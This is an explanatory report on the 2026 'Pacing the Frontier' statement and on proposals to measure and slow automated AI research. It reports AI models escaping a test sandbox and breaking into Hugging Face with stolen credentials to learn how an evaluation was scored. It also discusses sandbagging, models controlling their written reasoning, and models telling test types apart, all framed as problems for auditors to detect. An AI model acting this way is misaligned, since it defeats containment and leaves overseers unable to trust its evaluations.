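# The July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" Statement and the Tools It Requests for Slowing AI Development

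## What the July 2026 statement asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a public statement of about 150 words, published online on 28 July 2026 with the signatures of more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies. Its only request is for the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want a workable way to slow down to exist before anyone needs it. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not propose a law, treaty, cap, inspectorate or any other mechanism.

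Some early coverage missed that distinction. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), a CNN wire story, said staff were urging the government to slow development outright. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) correctly reported on the first day that the letter was not a call to stop.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Training creates or improves a model, while inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Both use compute, or processing power, most of which comes from specialised chips. The same chips can often do either job, so a company can shift them between serving customers and building its next model.

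Automated AI research is AI research and engineering that AI systems carry out with little or no human work. If it goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. People use that phrase for different degrees of automation. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), used it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote that it had not reached that point. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), thinks a weak form had already begun in the industry, because AI was doing part of the software engineering.

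### June and July 2026

Anthropic's June post, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, made much of the case that the signatories took up in July. They argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development to give institutions and alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend) time to catch up. They wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

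It did not offer to go first. Quartz reported that Clark, speaking to CNN, compared his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and said that "at some point in the future we might want that option". Quartz also reported that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing that week, and had earlier walked back a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous.

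OpenAI disclosed that in July two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, escaped a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gives the early explanation that the models were after the answers to the test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI said the research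 system was an internal prototype it had never intended to release publicly.

The statement does not mention the break-in, but the incident shaped how people read it. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that misalignment (a system behaving in ways its developers did not intend) and recursive self-improvement "go hand in hand", because it would be insane to give AI systems control of AI development before they are clearly aligned. But the break-in is evidence about containment and has little bearing on the pace of AI research, since a model can escape a test environment without any acceleration in research.

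### The argument in the text

The signatories begin by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this isn't guaranteed. Their argument then starts from the leading companies' belief that they "could be close to automating AI research". That belief was already public. Clark had put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Anthropic reported in a June post that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. OpenAI had published its concerns about recursive self-improvement in December 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) noted.

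Automation could accelerate AI development because human working speed limits how fast models improve as long as people write the code, pick the experiments and interpret the results. If AI systems did this work instead, the main limits would be the supply of compute and how quickly the systems found more efficient methods. Hammond adds that the slowness of human work used to leave time between model generations for researchers to study a new model and for everyone else to adapt to it.

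Anthropic also gives a reason for doubt based on Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the overall pace. The company had already run into this when human review of code became the bottleneck. It describes three possible futures: progress stalls, which it thinks unlikely; people keep setting the direction while AI does most of the work; or AI systems build their successors unaided. This uncertainty supports the signatories' statement that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict. They claim only "a real risk" that capabilities outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and they give no probability or date.

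The signatories argue that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". They would use the time to work on emerging risks, security measures and stronger oversight, which are very broad categories. Drake Thomas, a signatory at Anthropic, gave his own specifics in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. Thomas wants far better interpretability (the study of how models work internally), a well-funded set of outside auditors with practice inspecting AI companies, stronger means of controlling AI systems, and better preparation against biological threats.

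The signatories believe competition keeps companies and countries from gaining that time on their own. Anthropic had argued in June that a single lab could pause immediately, but that doing so would mostly change who leads. Hammond calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing regardless of what the others do, though all would be better off if all held back.

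Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects that description. He thinks the danger is already great enough that no one at a frontier lab can rationally continue capabilities research, and that if one lab stopped, it would be easier for others to stop. As Irving points out, the disagreement depends on how large the danger is. If continuing is bad enough for the company that continues, its competitors' behaviour doesn't matter much.

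The remaining premise is that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Anthropic writes that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide in advance what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Governments have built verification for other technologies, and Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an example, but that work took decades, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, adds that people had argued at length about whether to slow down but paid little attention to how. The ideas in circulation included taxes on tokens (the units of text that models process), moratoriums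 on data centers and six-month pauses in training runs.

The request begins with the phrase "Building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", but the signatories do not identify this work. They most likely mean the Trump administration's actions that summer. Nolan describes two months in which officials restricted frontier models and selectively allowed some releases, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found capabilities similar to those behind the Anthropic restrictions. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the phrase similarly, as a pitch to the White House that ties the new effort to existing policy.

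If that reading is right, the signatories are asking for much more than an extension. Officials who monitor releases see a model only when a company is ready to sell it, but automated research happens inside the company, with models that outsiders may never see. The more capable of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was one of these internal models.

### Pacing, pausing and withholding a model

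Pacing AI development means deliberately controlling how fast the most advanced capabilities improve. A pause, or temporary halt, is the extreme case. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares the two to driving a car. He says pausing is stepping on the brakes, while pacing is keeping the brakes in working order and not bolting on a rocket engine that nobody can switch off. Dean Ball, a signatory and head of strategic futures at OpenAI, envisions a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's", in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz.

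Anton Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) describes pacing as choosing to go faster when security and resilience look adequate and slower when institutions are about to fall behind. He thinks a pause is a blunder, because whoever halts may have to resume later from a worse position. He also separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone could want strict safety standards and not care about speed, or could oppose most regulation and still favour slower frontier development because they think defenders who have time to react will need fewer rules.

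The distinction has become blurred in politics. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that the signatories had called for "a pause button", and demanded that the companies pause immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Amodei, the best-known signatory, has since written in an essay that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) criticises the essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

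Delaying a release does not by itself slow development. A company that withholds a finished model from customers can still use it to develop the next one, in which case capabilities keep improving at the same rate, out of public view. Hammond suspects that companies will keep new frontier models private by default once they arrive almost daily. A rule that covered only releases would then address very little of what worries the signatories.

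### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier*, in a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) on the first day, listed 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The count was 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote a day later, and a later copy of *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,386, with the text unchanged. Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, and Mowshowitz reprints his figures.

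| Employer | Signatures on 28 July, from akrolsmir | Trask's count, from Mowshowitz | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

Anthropic's employees supplied 47% of the first day's signatures, although Anthropic had the smallest of the three workforces that Trask measured. About 4% of staff across the three companies signed. These percentages are rough because Trask took workforce sizes from LinkedIn and counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count a person twice if the name also appears in their job title. The Google row also probably mixes two populations, because 10,219 looks like the staff of Google DeepMind alone, while the signatories include people from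 Google Cloud. A low share also doesn't show how many employees disagreed. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and a far larger fraction of those signed.

The list was unusual because of its senior signatories. Amodei signed as chief executive of Anthropic, along with his co-founders Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. So did the chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines, Shengjia Zhao and John Schulman, and two Google executives, Jasjeet Sekhon and Anca Dragan. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, appear only on the later copy. Sutskever added a warning to his signature that the effort works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

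SpaceX, which owns xAI, was the one developer Mowshowitz found conspicuously missing. The names at the top of the list also don't include the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, separately from their employees who signed it. OpenAI wrote that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, with other labs and the open-source community. Anthropic said it supported the statement and that its June research pointed to the same need.

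In September, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be courting public favour with their warnings and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). That suspicion applies more to any mechanism the companies later support than to the July statement, which contains no rules that anyone could shape in their own favour.

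### The dispute over the wording

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of AI destroying humanity, reviewed the statement clause by clause and found most of it too soft. Mowshowitz published the criticism with his own replies. Soares objects to the phrase "To realize AI's potential". He says experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he writes, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement with the better commutes it might bring.

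The phrase "emerging risks" seems ambiguous to Soares. A casual reader will think of the recent hacking incidents, while signatories may mean machines that replace humanity. He considers security measures futile once recursive self-improvement is well under way, and he does not see how oversight would solve the problem. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

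Mowshowitz agrees with much of this criticism. He too found the opening sentence weak, and he prefers Soares's version of the clause about buying time. But he thinks many people would not have signed if the statement had used the word "stop". He believes the statement was deliberately ambiguous about risks, and rightly so, because this let people sign who agree that the world should prepare but may agree on little else. He thinks security and oversight are necessary and that nobody had presented them as sufficient. Soares considers "pace" a weasel word, but Mowshowitz thinks it is one of the best word choices in the text.

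The claim that stronger wording would have lost signatures can't be tested, but the signatories' personal comments make it plausible. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40%. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, can imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban on AI development. Ball does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, and Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposes stopping and promises to fight any permanent pause. It seems unlikely that all four would have signed Soares's sentence. The signatures therefore show support for being prepared, not necessarily for a slowdown.

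The policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out that the letter does not specify what an intervention would look like or offer evidence that would settle the matter for lawmakers. By November, Leicht was complaining that no one knew what pacing meant in practice. As a result, he said, opponents attacked measures that supporters did not want, and supporters claimed benefits that might never arrive. He expects politicians to choose a blunt measure if they become alarmed before a better design is ready. They might shut down a lab or two, ban the deployment of new models, or order companies to put all their compute into external inference (running models for outside customers).

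Leicht sorts the tools worth preparing into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. Input limits restrict the resources, above all compute, that companies use to improve AI. Safety gates are standards a developer must meet before continuing development, so the pace depends on how quickly developers can meet them. Speed limits cap progress over a given period, regardless of the resources used. Input limits are the most popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but Leicht thinks companies could game them fairly easily. He would combine all three in sequence, though he considers most ways of implementing any of them almost unworkable today.

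## Measuring acceleration and deciding when to slow down

A government that could slow AI development would still have to decide when to do so, and the signatories suggest no test for that decision. It would need to know how much AI research is now done by AI systems, and whether capabilities are improving faster as a result. Automating more of the research may not speed up progress, because the steps that aren't automated can limit the overall pace, as Amdahl's law describes.

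### Capability scores and task lengths

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can place models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. This is useful because models soon score too high on individual benchmarks for those benchmarks to distinguish between them. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, and METR has an index called the MCI.

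As with IQ, the spacing of points on such a scale comes from statistical assumptions, so a ten-point rise at the top may not be the same improvement as a ten-point rise lower down. The measured trend also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four metrics and found that progress accelerated on three of them around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The gains were concentrated in coding and mathematics. Progress on the fourth metric, based on WeirdML V2, remained linear. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their recent training on such conditions.

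METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then ran the models on the same tasks. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

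Hours of human work are easier to grasp than index points, but benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated.

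Long tasks are expensive to calibrate as well. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

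### How much of the research AI does

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that frontier companies publish figures on how much research and development AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic's widely reported estimate of AI's share of the work is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

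IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous.

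This measure comes closer than any benchmark to what the signatories worry about. But Claude rated itself, and a percentage of tasks doesn't show which tasks determine how fast development goes. Asking staff how much faster they work also has problems. METR (2026) reviewed a survey of this kind in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited earlier research showing that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions.

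Full automation would also require what researchers call taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score for choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes another Anthropic experiment, in which models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. However, both results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and a company also has to decide which problems to study.

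### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually appears at position i, its loss over N tokens is

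L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values mean better prediction.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An employee of METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), prefers loss to compute alone as a basis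 for pacing, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Its largest gap is reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's post for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
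| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Comparing models from different companies is even harder because each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

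### Conflicting evidence on speed

OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources spent on training, would have suggested that the decline would slow.

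The break alone does not show that AI caused the acceleration. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, in similar terms. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog, so the next few models will help test this explanation.

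The measurement has also drawn criticism. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Others worry that a test made of code makes recent models look better than they are, because developers train them more heavily on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured loss on code, web text and miscellaneous data for models with public weights, and found that the choice of data made little difference to his results.

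The ECI and the MCI show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR offered on 5 December, in a lightly reviewed note, that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A regulator using loss would have had cause for alarm in early 2026, while one relying on the ECI would not.

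Anthropic's August risk report said AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A month later, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build its successors. METR then investigated inside the company, and most of the staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

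Outsiders have offered some of those interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of AECI scores with different trend lines and found that a jump at the release of Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the data well. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist noticed that the ECI slope roughly doubled once for each company, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. Nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, since agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's may therefore reflect the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI saw a year earlier.

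Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had set a new, higher trend line, but IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

IFP thinks even full automation of AI research might only keep the current trend going. A shortage of data could hold capabilities back, and gains in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. So far, the evidence that AI is doing more of the research is much stronger than the evidence that this has sped up progress.

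### Choosing a threshold

IFP bases its definition of pacing on this uncertainty and proposes an "if-then" rule. The government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If an activity crossed its threshold, policy would encourage companies to move compute and talent away from it. Companies could use those resources to serve existing models, build new applications, make models safer, or make society more resilient, for instance against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

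People who disagree about the future could accept such a rule for different reasons. Someone who expects no sudden acceleration gives up little, because the restriction would never take effect. Like Dean Ball, IFP thinks paced development could still be much faster than today's. It mainly wants to prevent weekly or daily jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos.

However, IFP has not set the thresholds, and its open questions include which activities to choose and how long policymakers would have to act if progress stayed exponential. Without numbers, its rule is a template for an agreement that someone still has to negotiate. Its near-term recommendations are mostly preparatory, such as better information about automated research and guidelines from CAISI, the federal body that tests advanced AI models.

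*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends slowing aggressively at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, when AI fully automates software engineering at an AI company. Under the group's working definition, a company has reached this milestone when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than go without AI. The group's members have median forecasts ranging from 2027 to 2030, each with substantial uncertainty. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa used a simpler model with eight parameters to predict that AI would reach a more demanding milestone, doing 99% of AI research and development, around 2032.

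IFP's proposal would identify dangerous activities and shift resources away from them, while the AI Futures Project's would slow the whole frontier when automation reached a certain level. A general slowdown leaves less room to argue over which experiments are dangerous, but it also stops harmless work. Its trigger is also hard to observe, because no company will actually choose between its engineers and its AI systems to inform a regulator. Officials would have to infer which it would choose from evidence such as Anthropic's automation ratings, which already require a good deal of interpretation.

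The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether to begin aggressive pacing today. Some think it would clearly do good in expectation, while others consider it neutral or weakly good. They disagree partly because their forecasts for Automated Coder differ. Slowing early mostly delays Automated Coder and adds less time to the period after it, when they expect AI to improve fastest, so it would be a poor choice if most of the risk comes late.

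An early slowdown might shrink the US lead over China and leave less room to slow down later, but it might also give American companies time to improve their security before they build models that would be more dangerous if stolen. Waiting is also risky, because a government could change its mind, or take so long to agree that Automated Coder has arrived that AI has already passed more dangerous milestones. All the members support piloting a moderate form of pacing immediately, to gain the experience needed for a stricter version.

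### What happens once a score has consequences

Companies would gain a strong reason to lower their scores if a high score could halt a training run or force them to shift their compute. A developer could train a model to underperform on tests of AI research, a practice known as sandbagging. A model might also sandbag without being trained to.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging by giving a model a little extra training, called fine-tuning, on research tasks. If the model has hidden skills, its performance should rise faster than a short course of training could explain. Automated auditors could also search the company's research for signs that it had trained a model to fail. METR used related checks on GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning and a checklist of assurances from OpenAI helped METR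 conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR added that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

In a later experiment described in METR's notes, a small amount of fine-tuning raised models' ability to control their written reasoning on unfamiliar tasks from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but reviewing a model's reasoning can be less reliable if the model can control what it writes. In November, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A model that can do so could behave well on alignment tests and deliberately underperform on capability tests.

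Loss can be manipulated in other ways. Kaplan warns that companies could shift it by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter. Even if companies didn't game a loss-based cap, they could still improve models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

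Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and modelled their ECI scores from their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. The ratio is 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%, so he concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. He is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models. Those companies might also put far more effort into reinforcement learning once a cap left them no other way to improve.

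Kaplan would use several measures together, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. Manipulating all of them would be harder than manipulating one. But the measures already give conflicting results without anyone trying to distort them, so an agreement would also need a rule for what happens when only one crosses its limit.

None of this helps if a company keeps its strongest model out of the tests. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that auditors see evaluations of internal models, and IFP wants Congress to require disclosures about automated research and protect whistleblowers. Officials would also need to define what counts as a new model. In METR's Anthropic data, dprkay noticed pairs of scores that appear to come from different versions of the same pretrained model. The paired scores differed by about 1.6 points, or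 three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If a company reported only the earlier version, its results would be slightly out of date even though it hadn't hidden a separate model.

Delay would be a problem even with full cooperation. METR dates the break in OpenAI's loss curve to February 2026, but the public first saw the data in November. Quarterly reporting would shorten that delay, though analysts would still need data from several models after a change in trend to distinguish it from noise. Anthropic's estimate of the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so it could have crossed a 10% threshold between two half-yearly reports. Loss gives some advance notice because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Setting the threshold well below the level that causes concern would also help, but some slowdowns would then prove unnecessary.

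## Limits on how companies use their computing power

Much of the reason to use compute limits to pace AI development is that officials can count the chips companies use for AI research, even if they can't agree on how fast that research is moving. Companies need compute to test ideas and train models. As they automate their research, they also need it to run the AI systems that do the work. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

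Only a few developers use compute on that scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, while Google DeepMind had 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Some of these estimates are very rough. For example, DeepMind's true figure could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million.

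Outsiders can sometimes estimate a company's total computing power without an inspection. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 1.74 million H100 equivalents based on the electrical power it disclosed, and at 1.64 million based on its reported cloud spending. The two kinds of evidence agree less closely for Anthropic, which reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025 but had about 75% as much power, according to an OpenAI memo. Both companies rent nearly all their chips, so a regulator could also compare their figures with their cloud providers' records.

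Regulating five companies would leave many chips uncovered. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### How companies divide their compute now

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, after giving research a larger share in 2024. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or about 60% and 40%. Research kept the larger share in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion and less than a third of it went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). These are shares of spending, so they match shares of chips only if both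 uses cost about the same per chip.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research and other work, including generating synthetic data, which is training material made by AI models. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it suggests that a limit on total research compute would cover much that a limit on final training runs would miss.

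### A minimum share for customers

The AI Futures Project proposes that the government require frontier companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, on external inference. The companies could keep earning money from their existing models but would have less compute for building better ones. IFP's if-then rule would move compute in a similar direction.

Under a 70% minimum, a company that started with OpenAI's even split would have to serve 40% more inference from the same chips. Given its split in early 2026, Anthropic would have had to more than double the share of computing power it used to serve customers. It might have found enough customers, since Epoch AI describes demand for its models as growing rapidly. A company that couldn't find enough would have to cut its prices or leave chips idle.

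If the minimum is 100%, the rule amounts to a pause. Companies must leave idle any chip that isn't serving an outside customer, so they have no compute for frontier training. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order this with almost no preparation because it is simple to enforce. It suggests using the pause as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready. During the pause, staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. Companies could also generate large amounts of training data before the pause began and use it as soon as the pause ended.

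A complete pause would also stop any safety research that needs the companies' own compute. The government could exempt this research, but it would then have to decide what counts as safety research.

### A minimum share for published safety research

Many projects are difficult to classify because they advance both safety and capabilities. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and companies will always know more about their own projects than a regulator does. If the government simply ordered companies to spend 25% of their compute on safety, they would have a strong incentive to relabel capabilities work as safety work.

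The group proposes checking whether companies publish the work, based on an idea it credits to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute, for example 25%, on safety research and publish the code and results, or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with all its competitors. It would do better to run such projects on its remaining compute, where it can keep the results secret.

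However, publishing everything could make the research worse. Safety researchers learn most from experiments on a company's newest models and production code, and a company won't allow those experiments if its trade secrets must be published with the results. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt some material from publication in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any advance in capabilities still became public.

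The group would begin with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. Officials would adjust the disclosure rules until the work seemed to produce safety results without much capabilities progress, and then raise the share toward 25%. The group also considers a private version a competitive option. Auditors would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using its findings in frontier models, and officials would set the minimum accordingly. This version protects company secrets better but requires the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

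Publication takes away a company's private advantage, but it doesn't stop a discovery from speeding up the field. If a safety team publishes a better way to train models, every developer can use it, including developers in countries without a similar rule. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what works can reproduce frontier results for a fraction of the original cost. The AI Futures Project recognises a version of this problem and limits the domestic publication rule to safety research because it doubts that the United States should make all of its AI research public on its own.

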